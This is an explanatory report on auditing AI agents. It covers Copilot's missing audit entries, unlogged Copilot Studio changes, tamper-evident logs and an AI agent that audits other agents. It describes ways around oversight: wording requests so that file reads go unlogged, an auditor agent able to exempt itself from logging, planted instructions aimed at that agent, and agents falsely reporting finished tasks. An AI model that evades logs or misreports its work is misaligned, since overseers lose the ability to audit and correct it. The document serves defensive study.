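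A stated purpose is more useful if a program can check it. The analyst would enter a case number, and the program would confirm that the case was open, that she was assigned to it, and that it covered the account and dates in her search. Checks like these could have caught both failures that POGO describes, the missing approval and the wrong dates. They would also catch an analyst who starts with a valid target and then searches for someone outside the case. In one of the 12 cases, an analyst did this by looking up a target's relative in the United States.

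The NSA's long delay suggests that such checks are hard to add to many old systems. A company whose staff ask their questions through one agent can add them more easily by putting them in front of the agent. But it also has to block direct access to the same data.

The FBI's experience is more encouraging. It ran close to 5 million searches of the same surveillance data from 2019 to 2022, many of them improper, but the Justice Department's watchdog has since found that the widespread violations have ended. The government attributes a large fall in the FBI's searches about Americans to technical and policy controls and to more caution by individual employees, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. Several reforms happened together, so the figures cannot show which one helped. Caution may also have discouraged some legitimate searches.

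Two-person approval suits searches about named colleagues, because they are sensitive and should be fairly rare. If the company's agent receives 300 questions a week and 12 of them name a colleague, an approver has time to read all 12, but if all 300 need approval, she will start approving them without reading them. The system should choose the approver, since an employee who can choose will ask a friend, and it should never choose the person the search is about.

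An employee could avoid a rule that checks only for names by entering an account number, or by asking for everyone who signed in from Leeds on a day when only one colleague was there. The program should therefore count the people in the result and require approval when there are fewer than, say, five. An on-call analyst may have to search at night without waiting for approval, and someone else should then review the search the next day.

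The agent may examine hundreds of accounts in a night, and nobody could approve each check. Requiring approval makes more sense when a person asks to open the agent's findings about a colleague.

Reviewers from outside the security team are important because that team has the widest access and often runs the agent. They could come from internal audit. They need to see the question, its purpose and who asked it, but not always the answer, which may be private. Random checks alone will mostly catch people who misuse the agent repeatedly. If reviewers read 5% of searches, they have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of six improper searches, the number the NSA newcomer made on his first day. With 20 improper searches, the chance rises to 64%. Reviewers should therefore also look specifically at searches about people in the requester's own team or chain of management.

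Reviewers need complete logs that name the employee behind each request. In 2021 the NSA's inspectors found 11 systems that appeared not to be sending data to the agency's central audit system, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. One had sent nothing for about 18 months, and roughly six months of its records no longer existed. A company can detect such gaps by running a known test search on each system every day and checking that the record of it reaches the reviewers.

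Deleting old data limits what a future insider can find, and privacy law may require it. Deletion is harder once the data has been copied. The same inspectors judged the NSA's deletion procedures generally effective but found that inconsistent identifiers left some data behind. A company agent also makes copies, in chat histories, summaries and its stored picture of the organisation. If it summarised an employee's sick leave for an investigation, deleting the personnel record leaves the summary in place unless both carry the same identifier.

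A company should keep its record of searches longer than the data they returned. The man who confessed in 2011 described a search from 2004, and a company that deleted its search records after a year could not check such a confession or look for other searches. The company also has to keep some security data longer than a cautious privacy officer would like. If it deletes sign-in records after 90 days, an account used only to close the books each January will look abandoned by May. It could keep just the date of each account's last sign-in and delete the rest.

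## Records of what an agent did: Copilot's missing entries and tamper-evident logs

A reviewer can find an improper search only if the log has an entry for it. In 2025 a researcher discovered that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read a file for an employee without leaving the usual entry. Companies also use audit logs to check what security agents did, and although Copilot is not one, it reads company data as they do.

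Most of the evidence on Copilot's missing log entries comes from the man who reported them. He quotes Microsoft's replies, and one outside writer tested the fix. The cryptography behind tamper-evident logs is old and well understood, but the work on applying it to AI agents consists of small experiments and a vendor's design paper.

### A summary without a link

In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman, the security training company's technology chief, says he found the fault on 4 July 2025. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log recorded that Copilot had opened the file for him. He then made the same request but told Copilot not to give him a link. Copilot produced the summary, but the log had no record of the file. By his account, this worked on any file, including files he had not opened through Copilot before.

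Korman was testing a feature that depended on the log when he happened to notice that entries were sometimes missing. Employees with no bad intentions had therefore probably caused gaps too.

Korman describes the resulting log as empty. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), Copilot did produce an audit event, but without the file's name. In that case, an investigator could still see when an employee had used Copilot, but a search of the log for everyone who had opened the supplier contracts would miss that employee.

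She had no file-access entry to check either. When an employee opens a file directly, Microsoft's log records a file access, but when Copilot opens it for him, the log records only a Copilot interaction. Korman thinks this is correct, since the employee did not open the file himself. But it meant that only one log entry could connect the employee to the file, and that entry was incomplete.

### What Microsoft told its customers

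Korman reported the fault to the Microsoft Security Response Center. On 7 July the status of his report changed to show that staff were trying to reproduce the fault. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although the status had not changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would complete the repair on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. He published his post on 19 August.

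He had also asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers when customers have to act, and that they would get this fix automatically. Korman objected that this contradicted the company's own policy. In Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had introduced CVE numbers for flaws in cloud services. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) reports that the company promised them for critical flaws even if customers had nothing to do. Microsoft then told Korman that it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical". He concedes that the decision fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy and had not known that Microsoft had rated the flaw at all.

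On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers. They had to learn about the fault from his post or from the press.

Microsoft's reasoning works for most flaws in a cloud service, because customers have nothing to install once Microsoft has made the repair. It works less well for a gap in a log, because old entries stay incomplete after the repair. Suppose a company had cleared an employee in June because the log showed no access to a confidential file. It would now have a reason to reopen the case, but wouldn't know that unless somebody told it about the fault. Korman also notes that companies subject to HIPAA, the US law on health data, may rely on the log to meet their legal duties.

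The gap may have existed for more than a year. Korman later added that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year before him. heise online's *AI assistant* says Bargury did so in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If it was the same fault, anyone who heard the talk could have used it for a year.

To test the repair, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record named the files that Copilot had read. The test covered only one way of phrasing the request, so other phrasings might still leave a gap in the record.

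### Unrecorded changes to agents

Researchers at Datadog, which sells log monitoring, found a related fault in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how they created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours. They then compared what they had done with the events that Microsoft's documentation said the log would contain. Four kinds of change had left no entry:

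- removing the requirement to sign in before using the agent
- switching off a separate record of the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other employees
- publishing a new version of it.

Someone with editing rights could have combined these changes to open an agent to anonymous visitors, stop recording its conversations and extract company data from outside. Copilot's interaction records would not have shown the visits, because Microsoft creates those records only for signed-in users. The company could still have seen from its general sign-in records who had been working in Copilot Studio, but not what they had changed.

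Datadog reported the fault on 2 September 2025. Microsoft repaired it by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events now appeared. In November, however, the events for the sign-in requirement and the conversation record were missing again. After several more exchanges, Microsoft replied in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

A log that passes a test once may later miss entries, because the vendor keeps changing the service. A company that runs a known test search every day should also regularly make known changes to a test agent, and check that the search and the changes all leave entries.

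### An agent that uses a person's token

Even a complete entry can identify the wrong actor. Suppose a security analyst lets the agent work with her own access token, and it disables the departed clerk's account. The log will show that the analyst disabled it. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that nobody reading the logs can tell whether she or the agent did it. She may therefore be blamed if the agent disables the wrong account, and she could also blame the agent after disabling a colleague's account out of spite.

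Giving the agent its own identity, as Entra Agent ID does, solves half of this problem. The log then shows that agent 20 disabled the account, but not who asked it to. An investigator needs both names, and sometimes more. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Agent A hands a task to Agent B, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log contains only Agent B's request, an investigator will begin with the wrong agent and may never learn that Agent A started the task.

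A log is also less reliable if it copies the requester's name from a message the agent writes, because an attacker's planted text could make the agent write someone else's name. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent has to prove its own identity with a short-lived credential when it connects, and the system ignores any name the agent gives in the message. A company can similarly take the requester's name from the employee's sign-in.

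### What a useful entry contains

If the agent disabled account 4417 in the middle of the night, an investigator would want the following:

| Part of the entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent 20 | Which of 20 similar agents acted? |
| Requester | The on-call analyst | Who asked for this? |
| Authority | Case 318, with the duty manager's approval at 03:12 | Did the agent have permission for this particular action? |
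| Input | The analyst's request and the three log entries the agent read | Did false or planted evidence mislead it? |
| Action | Disable account 4417 | What did it try to do? |
| Result | Success at 03:13 | Did the attempt work? |
| Software version | Model, instructions and tools in use that night | Could a vendor's change explain the decision? |

Copilot's records can hold much of this. Microsoft lists fields for the user, the agent and model and their versions, and the files Copilot used, along with what it did to each file and whether it succeeded. Another field shows whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in a file. The common fields also include details of any policy that blocked Copilot's access, but there is no common field for a person who approved an action.

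These records are part of Microsoft's standard auditing for its own AI products. For other companies' AI applications, a customer must turn on a pay-as-you-go service, and Microsoft then keeps the records for 180 days. A company could therefore have a detailed record of Copilot's activity and nothing comparable for another vendor's agent.

Nian and colleagues provide a way of judging whether records like these are good enough. They define accountability as an auditor's ability to decide whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. They argue that this requires five properties:

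- **Action recoverability.** The auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. A log that shows a database query took place, but not what the agent asked or received, fails this test.
- **Lifecycle coverage.** The log includes the steps around an action, such as failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers.
- **Policy checkability.** The log contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
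- **Responsibility attribution.** The auditor can trace the action back through every person and program involved.
- **Evidence integrity.** The auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the log.

Their example of lifecycle coverage is an agent that sends an email containing customer data. The log shows only that the agent looked up the data and sent the message. It leaves out that a policy check blocked an earlier version, the agent changed the wording, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent found a way around the policy.

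Whether a company can check that an agent followed a rule depends on which fields the log has. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as a requirement for approval before an agent uses a certain tool. Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log cannot settle the question. They prove that if a field the rule needs is missing from all the relevant entries, the log can never settle the question. In the hypothetical company, a log with no approval field could contain ten million entries and still not show whether anyone approved disabling account 4417. The proof is simple, as they admit, but a company can apply the result before buying an agent by writing down the rules it expects to enforce and checking that the log has a field for every fact they require.

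None of the earlier approaches they reviewed covers all five properties, and only two offer any protection against undetected changes to the log.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

Such protection usually starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a hash. The fingerprints used for version pinning are hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. Changing even one letter of the text will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

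In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so the following example uses a toy version with a starting value of 0. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number that stands for the text of the entry, and keeps the last three digits.

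| i | Entry | Number for the text | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 20 reads the sign-ins for account 4417 | 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Agent 20 disables account 4417 | 655 | 412 × 7 + 655 = 3,539 | 539 |
| 3 | Agent 20 closes the case | 508 | 539 × 7 + 508 = 4,281 | 281 |

Suppose somebody later edits entry 2 so that agent 19 appears to have disabled the account, which changes the number for its text to 656. The second hash should then be 540 and the third 288. The log still contains 539 and 281, so anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the log has been changed. If somebody deletes entry 2 instead, the hash after "Agent 20 closes the case" should be 392, but the log still contains 281. This toy version is easy to cheat because many texts share the same three digits. SHA-256 removes that weakness.

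A chain alone does not protect the log from a person who controls all of it. After editing entry 2, that person can replace 539 with 540 and 281 with 288, and every calculation will work again. Deleting entry 3 is even easier and leaves a valid chain of two entries.

To detect this, somebody else needs a copy of the latest hash. If internal audit has written down 281, a log that ends in 288 or 539 must have changed. If internal audit receives a new hash every hour, an insider can still rewrite whatever the company has logged since the last one. A real hash is only 32 bytes long, so sending one every minute would use almost no bandwidth.

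Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published an influential design in the late 1990s for secure logs on computers that an attacker might take over. The computer uses a secret key to protect each entry, then calculates a new key and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday finds only the current key and cannot use it to forge Monday's entries.

### Finding one entry among a million

Hash chains are cumbersome when an auditor wants to check a single entry. Suppose the log has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries and she holds only the latest hash. To confirm that the first entry belongs to the chain, she has to recalculate every hash after it. Even if the chain uses a 32-byte hash of each entry instead of the full text, she needs about 34 megabytes of data.

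A Merkle tree reduces this to 640 bytes. The operator hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, the calculation is:

- A = H(hash of entry 1, hash of entry 2)
- B = H(hash of entry 3, hash of entry 4)
- root = H(A, B)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry, the hash of entry 4, and A. She hashes entry 3 herself, combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get B, and combines A with B to get the root. If this root matches the one she already has, the entry is in the log and nobody has changed it.

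This inclusion proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The proof for a log with 2²⁰ entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A vendor can also use the proof to show a customer that an entry is in a shared log without revealing other customers' entries.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described a log of this kind in 2009, for cases where nobody trusts the operator. Their design also lets the operator prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The operator could cheat by keeping two logs, and showing one to the company and the other to its auditor. The company and the auditor can catch this by comparing the roots they received.

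### Records kept by the party they describe

In most products, the agent's vendor also produces the log. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for Aurite AI, which is developing a control system for agents, argue that such a log is good enough for finding bugs but not for settling a dispute. A customer who asks whether the system stopped a forbidden action gets the answer from the vendor, whose own conduct is in question.

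Their "five primitives" are things a company needs to govern agents: finding out which agents exist, proving their identity, deciding what they may do before they do it, producing a record that others can check, and knowing which components each agent contains. They argue that none of the five can replace another. For example, a program that decides whether to allow an action cannot also provide independent evidence of its own decision.

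Oswal and Cadeddu's system records each decision in a signed hash chain. The customer can export the records and check them with a separate tool, without using any of the vendor's systems. Two details would be useful in any such export. First, it has to state which period it covers and whether the records for that period are complete. If the software cannot determine whether they are complete, it should report them as incomplete. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that they got this wrong at first. Second, each entry points to the definition of the action that applied at the time. Otherwise, if "disable account" originally meant a temporary block and later meant deletion, a reader could misinterpret the old entries.

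Signed records still need an outside copy. Nian and colleagues rank them as the strongest of their four levels of integrity, above simple hash chains, because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. But Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator who controls both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again, which only someone with an earlier export could prove.

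Oswal and Cadeddu have a product to sell, and their paper reports no measured results. Four of the five parts run in private pilots, and the fifth is not yet connected to the rest. But the argument about disputes does not depend on such results, and it applies to their product as much as to Microsoft's.

A signed chain would still not have solved Korman's problem, because hashes can't reveal an action that the log never recorded. Microsoft could have signed and chained the Copilot entry that lacked a file name, and every check would have succeeded, since nobody had changed the entry after Copilot produced it.

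### Comparing the agent's record with other systems

To find missing entries, a company needs a second record of what the agent did. If the agent disables an account, the identity service should have its own record of the change, which the company can compare with the agent's log. This is called reconciliation, and accountants do the same with a company's books and its bank statements.

Suppose the agent reports 1,000 actions in a day, and the systems it acted on record 1,004 under its identity. The agent's record is missing at least four actions, and could be missing more if it also lists actions that the systems didn't record. The company therefore has to match individual actions, preferably by a unique number that appears in both records. It might find that 994 match, six appear only in the agent's record and ten appear only in the systems' records.

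The six may be requests that failed before they reached their target, or the target's log may have a gap. The ten are more worrying. Some may be harmless, such as an action just after midnight that the two systems assigned to different days, or a retry that one system counted twice. Others could mean that the agent's software failed to log an action or that a thief was using the agent's identity, as in the earlier example of the stolen blueprint credential.

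The comparison is useful only if the agent cannot write to the other systems' logs. It also works better for changes than for reads, because many systems do not record every read. Microsoft's log had no separate file-access entry for what Copilot read, so that log contained nothing to compare with the incomplete Copilot entry. A company that wants to check its agent's record of what it read needs the systems holding its most sensitive files to log the agent's access independently.

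Oswal and Cadeddu use a similar comparison to find unregistered agents. They check program code, running software and issued credentials against each other. An agent that exists only in unused code does no harm, but a working credential that matches no known code needs an explanation.

### Writing the entry before the action

The company can prevent some gaps by routing the agent's actions through a gate that records each one before it happens and adds the result afterwards. An entry without a result shows that something went wrong partway through. A request that bypasses the gate will appear only in the target system's log.

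Nian and colleagues report tests of such a gate, called Aegis, which works with 14 kinds of agent software. It checks each tool call against the company's policy, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person, and records the decision in a signed hash chain. In the tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 ordinary calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users are unlikely to notice this, because a language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

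These results are strong evidence that the gate is fast, but weaker evidence that it stops attacks, because the researchers selected the 48 examples and did not report attackers adapting to the gate. Even for attacks of the same kind, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The false-alarm rate of 1.2% may also be inconvenient, since an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would produce 120 false alarms for human reviewers to check. Aegis also records only the program that made the call and its session, not the full chain of people and agents behind the call.

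If the gate stops working, the company has to choose between letting the agent act without a record and stopping it altogether. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses the action, and they acknowledge that a technical outage then stops legitimate work as well. With a security agent, an intruder could keep access until somebody repairs the gate. The company could prepare a separate emergency route, with its own log on another machine, for a few urgent actions such as blocking a sign-in.

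The other experiments in *Auditable Agents* examine how common the problems are and what an investigator can do when the logs are missing. An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The findings concern security in general, and the researchers treat them only as indirect evidence about logging. A project that does not check what goes into its tools may also keep unreliable records of what those tools did.

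For cases where logs are missing, the researchers tested a method that uses a secret key to slightly alter each agent's choice of words. Anyone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned about 82% to 87% of the text fragments correctly. In a harder test, with all labels identifying the agents removed, it named the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time. The alternatives reached at most 4.2%, but a result that is wrong more than three times in four can't support an accusation. The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it can't show whether an agent disabled an account, because that leaves no text to analyse.

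### The log as a store of sensitive data

Many people would like to see a security agent's detailed log, because it may show which employees are under investigation, which weaknesses the company has not yet fixed, and what staff have asked about their colleagues. The log analysis company Splunk warns that recording the text of employees' Copilot conversations in a general audit log would seriously violate their privacy. An attacker who took over one administrator's account could also read all of those conversations.

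Copilot's audit records therefore contain reference numbers for the messages instead of their text. An investigator who needs the text must look elsewhere and may not find it. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, explains that a record in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, can show the user, the time and the files but not the user's question. Either Purview never received the text, or the investigator doesn't have permission to read it. He recommends first sending a harmless made-up question to find out which. Without that test, an investigator who only lacks permission might conclude that Purview never received the text.

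The people who read the logs need supervision too. Redmond (2026), in *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions*, describes two new types of audit event that record who has opened Purview's tools. An organisation can use them to check whether an administrator has been opening compliance tools without a case to work on.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system is stricter with actions it does not recognise. It refuses the action and stores the names of the fields in the request, but not their contents, because nobody has yet decided which contents are safe to keep. The database has no column for the contents. It keeps one row for each type of action instead of one for each attempt, because an agent that keeps retrying could otherwise fill the database.

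This is reasonable for an action the system refused, because there is nothing to undo. But field names are not enough for an action that succeeded. If an entry showed that the agent disabled an account but left out the account number, it would be useless to the person trying to restore the account.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opponents in a lawsuit could use Copilot's records to demand every file it consulted, even briefly. This gives companies a reason to limit what they log, although the same records might help them prove that an employee did not see a file.

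A company can keep sensitive details outside the main log. The log's chain would contain the agent's identity, the action, the result and a hash of the sensitive text, and the text itself would be in an encrypted store that only a few investigators can open. An investigator can then check the text against the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

This arrangement also allows deletion. Removing an entry from a hash chain looks the same as tampering. Once any legal retention period has ended, the company can instead delete the text from the separate store and leave its hash in the chain. The chain will still pass every check, and an auditor will see that a text once existed.

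However, a hash of a short text can reveal the text. If the text is the name of an employee under investigation, anyone with the staff directory can hash all 1,000 names in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, store the number with the text, and delete both together.

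## An AI agent that audits other AI agents: nine agents at a healthcare company

A company that runs several AI agents has to check regularly that they store their credentials safely and still have the settings it chose. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company that gave this job to another AI agent, called Tony. Tony could sign in to all nine machines that the company's agents ran on, look for exposed keys and fix what it found.

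The paper is a first-hand account of one audit, with exact findings. Its only author is the vice-president of trust at Commure, who writes about "our production fleet" and reports no outside check of the results.

### Nine agents on nine machines

The company's subsidiaries supply hospital networks with software for clinical notes and contact with patients, among other things. The company's nine agents use Anthropic's Claude and run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model run commands, edit files and answer messages over long periods. Each agent has its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) on Google Cloud. Most of the machines have names from Tolkien.

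Tony is an OpenClaw agent too. It signs in to the machines over SSH, a standard way to run commands on a remote computer, and performs four kinds of scan:

- **Credentials.** Tony looks for passwords and keys in settings files, command histories and the agents' working folders.
- **File permissions.** It checks who can open the files that hold credentials.
- **Drift.** It compares the machines' security settings to find any that have diverged.
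- **Compliance.** It checks that every agent has the current rules against prompt injection.

The compliance scan can show that an agent has the rules, but not that it follows them. Maiti calls the defences at this level "the most brittle" of the four layers he designed, because they depend on the model following written instructions.

### The audit of 11 March

The paper gives results for one audit, on 11 March 2026.

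| Machine | What Tony found | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 credentials in a file that loads with the command line | High | Fixed |
| Galadriel | OpenClaw's settings file, with stored credentials, open to every account on the machine | High | Fixed |
| Boromir | The same fault in the settings file | High | Fixed |
| Gandalf | A key to the cloud service that runs Claude, in the same kind of start-up file | High | Fixed |
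| Gandalf | Settings files scattered through the working folder (three findings) | Medium | Open |
| Boromir | A settings file in the working folder containing tokens | Medium | Open |

The other six machines had no findings above low severity. Tony fixed all four serious faults the same day.

These results suggest the audit was worth doing. The company had tightened its standard machine image on 16 February and again on 9 March, and the February version restricted access to some credential files. Two days after the second change, Galadriel still had 12 credentials in a place that neither change covered.

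The repairs are less convincing. Tony deleted the credentials from the start-up files but saved backups, which may contain the same credentials. Maiti doesn't report that anyone replaced the keys. A program that copied a key before 11 March could keep using it until somebody cancelled it, even with stricter file permissions.

Tony also verified its own repairs. Maiti takes many of the threats he considers from a two-week laboratory study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked OpenClaw agents. Some of those agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A separate program that reread the permissions would have been a better check than Tony's own report.

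Other claims in the paper go further than its evidence. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but his dated milestones run from 3 February to 11 March, which is 36 days. Even if the deployment had continued to the end of March, the month he published the paper, it would have lasted only 56 days.

The abstract also presents all four layers of defence as deployed: an isolated environment for each agent, a proxy that holds the credentials so that agents never see them, limits on network destinations, and the rules against prompt injection. But a later section describes the first three as part of a "current migration target". Automated drift detection also appears only under that target, although it is one of Tony's four scans.

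Maiti claims in the abstract that his defences cover all 11 cases in the laboratory study, but in the conclusion he claims nine. The paper's table supports eight, because one of the nine was helpful behaviour that needed no defence. These counts come from comparing the defences with the cases on paper. Maiti does not report repeating the attacks against his defences or measuring how many faults Tony missed.

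### What Google's logs record about Tony

Maiti constrains Tony in three ways. Tony's cloud account has only the rights for managing the fleet, and only the owner can read the file with Tony's credentials. Google Cloud also records Tony's actions in Admin Activity logs that Tony cannot change or delete, in line with the principle that the audit agent "cannot modify its own audit trail".

Google's documentation supports only part of this. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, nobody can disable the Admin Activity logs, but these logs cover requests that change the configuration of Google Cloud resources, such as creating a machine or changing somebody's permissions. When Tony signs in to Galadriel and deletes a line from a file, it sends the command to Galadriel and makes no such request to Google, so these logs don't record the deletion.

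| What Tony does | Where Google Cloud records it |
|---|---|
| Changes a role or the audit-log settings | Admin Activity log, always |
| Reads the settings or contents of a cloud resource | Data Access log, off by default for most services |
| Connects to Galadriel over SSH | Possibly in a Data Access log, depending on the route and the settings |
| Deletes a line from a file on Galadriel | Neither log |

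The logs that Maiti relies on would therefore not contain the repairs of 11 March. Google Cloud advises customers who want a complete picture of what happens on a machine to export the machine's own logs, including its SSH server logs. The company's March image did record network traffic, which could show that Tony had connected to Galadriel but not what it did there.

Exported logs are also vulnerable here because Tony can sign in to the machine that produces them. With administrator rights, Tony could stop the export or change entries before they are sent. It would be safer to record every command at a gateway that Tony cannot administer, before the command reaches the machines. hoop.dev, which sells this kind of gateway, presents such records as a complement to Google's logs.

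Tony's right to configure audit logs is a separate problem. Maiti writes that Tony's account lacks the setIamPolicy permission "beyond audit log configuration". On Google Cloud, this permission lets an account edit a project's access policy, which contains both the audit-log settings and the list of who holds which role. Without a further limit, an account that can change the log settings can also grant itself new roles.

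Google Cloud's *Set limits on granting roles* explains how to attach a condition that restricts which roles the holder may grant. Such a condition could probably produce the narrow right that Maiti describes, but he doesn't mention one.

Even the narrow right would let Tony weaken the record of its own behaviour. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the holder can switch off Data Access logs for a project or exempt particular accounts. If the parent organisation has switched the logs on, nobody can switch them off for one project, but the holder can still exempt accounts.

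A change like this is itself logged. When researchers at the security company Permiso removed audit logging across a Google Cloud organisation, Google logged the removal in detail. The healthcare company would need an alert on such entries, sent to someone other than Tony. It could also remove Tony's right to change log settings, since none of the four scans needs it.

### The audit agent paradox

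Tony needs wide access to audit the machines, and that access makes it "the highest value target in the fleet". Maiti calls this the audit agent paradox and accepts that his constraints do not remove it.

Each agent has its own machine, so an attacker who takes over one agent would normally have to break into the other eight machines separately. OpenClaw recommends separate machines for users who don't trust each other, for much the same reason. Tony's SSH access undoes this separation, because anyone who controls Tony can reach all nine machines.

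An attacker might get to Tony through one of the agents it audits, because Tony reads command histories and working files that those agents can write. An attacker who had steered one agent could have it leave instructions there for Tony, much as Ghostjacking did in logs. This risk follows from Tony's design, as Maiti reports no attack on Tony and no test of one.

The shared framework adds to the risk. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that, by default, an agent can run commands on its machine without asking for approval. This default is meant for a personal assistant with one trusted user. Unless the company changed it, a manipulated Tony could run commands on nine machines without a person seeing them first.

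The same document advises people to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the resulting damage. OpenClaw's own safeguards have sometimes failed. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that relied on a hand-written list of protected settings. The developers did not add every new setting to the list, so a manipulated model with access to the right tool could change how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials. OpenClaw has since fixed the flaw, but an auditor that runs the same version as the agents it audits is exposed to the same flaws.

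Another flaw appeared in an April 2026 version of OpenClaw, after Tony's audit. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53856*, when OpenClaw restored a damaged settings file, it let too many accounts read the file. Tony had repaired the same kind of fault on Galadriel and Boromir a month earlier. The flaw is a good reason to repeat the scans, but it could also have exposed Tony's own settings file.

### Ordinary scanners and protected records

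Maiti suggests three alternatives for future work: scanners that are not AI agents, audit records protected by hardware, and separate systems for scanning and repair.

OpenClaw already includes an ordinary scanner. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the scanner reports settings files that every account can read, which was the fault on Galadriel and Boromir. It can also tighten the permissions automatically. According to a February 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation, this repair does not replace passwords or keys, so a person would still have had to replace them.

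The other two serious findings were keys in start-up files. A conventional program can find most keys by their format, because the services that issue them tend to use recognisable patterns. So fixed rules could probably have found all four serious faults. A language model would be more useful for finding a password mentioned in the middle of a conversation, but Maiti's results don't include a case like that.

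A fixed scanner cannot follow an instruction it finds in a file. It still needs access to the machines, and attackers can alter its code, as they did with Trivy. The company could reduce that access by running a copy of the scanner on each machine and having each copy only send out a report, so that no central account could open all nine machines. An intruder with full control of a machine could falsify its report, but could also hide files from Tony.

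A hardware security module addresses a narrower problem. It signs records with a secret key that never leaves the device, so an attacker who broke into the log server could not extract the key to forge signatures elsewhere. As with other signed logs, the log would still lack any SSH commands that nobody recorded, and the module would sign any false entries that Tony submitted.

### Separating scanning from repair

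Maiti only names the idea of a split. One way to build it for the nine machines would be as follows:

1. The scanner reads a fixed list of files and their permissions. It cannot change anything or contact the internet.
2. For each fault, it fills in a form with the machine, the file and the number of the rule that the file breaks. The form has no room for other text.
3. The repairer is a small program without a language model. It checks the fault itself and can then do only two things on its own authority: restrict a listed file to its owner, or remove a recognised key from a start-up file. With a person's approval, it can also ask the service that issued a key to cancel it.
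4. A third program checks the result. All three send their records to storage that none of them can alter.

An attacker who took over one half would gain much less than by taking over Tony.

| The attacker controls | What he can do | What he still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Tony, as Maiti describes it | Read and change whatever Tony's SSH access allows on nine machines, then report that all is well | Delete the Admin Activity logs |
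| The scanner | Steal any keys in the files it reads, and hide real faults | Change a file |
| The repairer | Steal keys from the start-up files, lock programs out of listed files and delete keys that agents need | Cancel keys without approval, or run other commands |
| Both halves | All of the above | Run other commands, or alter the records |

Losing control of the scanner would still be serious, because it has to read secrets to find them. The company could limit the damage by dividing the scanner's work again. A program can check a file's permissions without opening the file, and that check alone would have produced two of the four serious findings. Only the search for keys needs an account that can read the files' contents.

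This design depends on the repairer checking the file itself. If it simply accepted the scanner's form, an attacker who deceived the scanner could also direct the repairer, and the separate accounts would protect very little. With the check, a false report that Galadriel's settings are open to everyone has no effect. The limits on what the repairer may do also have to be set in its account's access rights, because an attacker who altered the repairer's code could ignore any limits written there.

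An hourly limit, like the one on disabling accounts, would cause little delay here. With a limit of two machines per hour, the last repair on 11 March would have waited an hour, while an attacker would need at least four hours to delete keys on all nine machines.

This design is slower when Tony's judgement would have been good. A new kind of fault has no rule number, so a person has to deal with it. That delay seems acceptable with only nine agents, where Tony had left four medium findings open anyway.

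### Guardian agents

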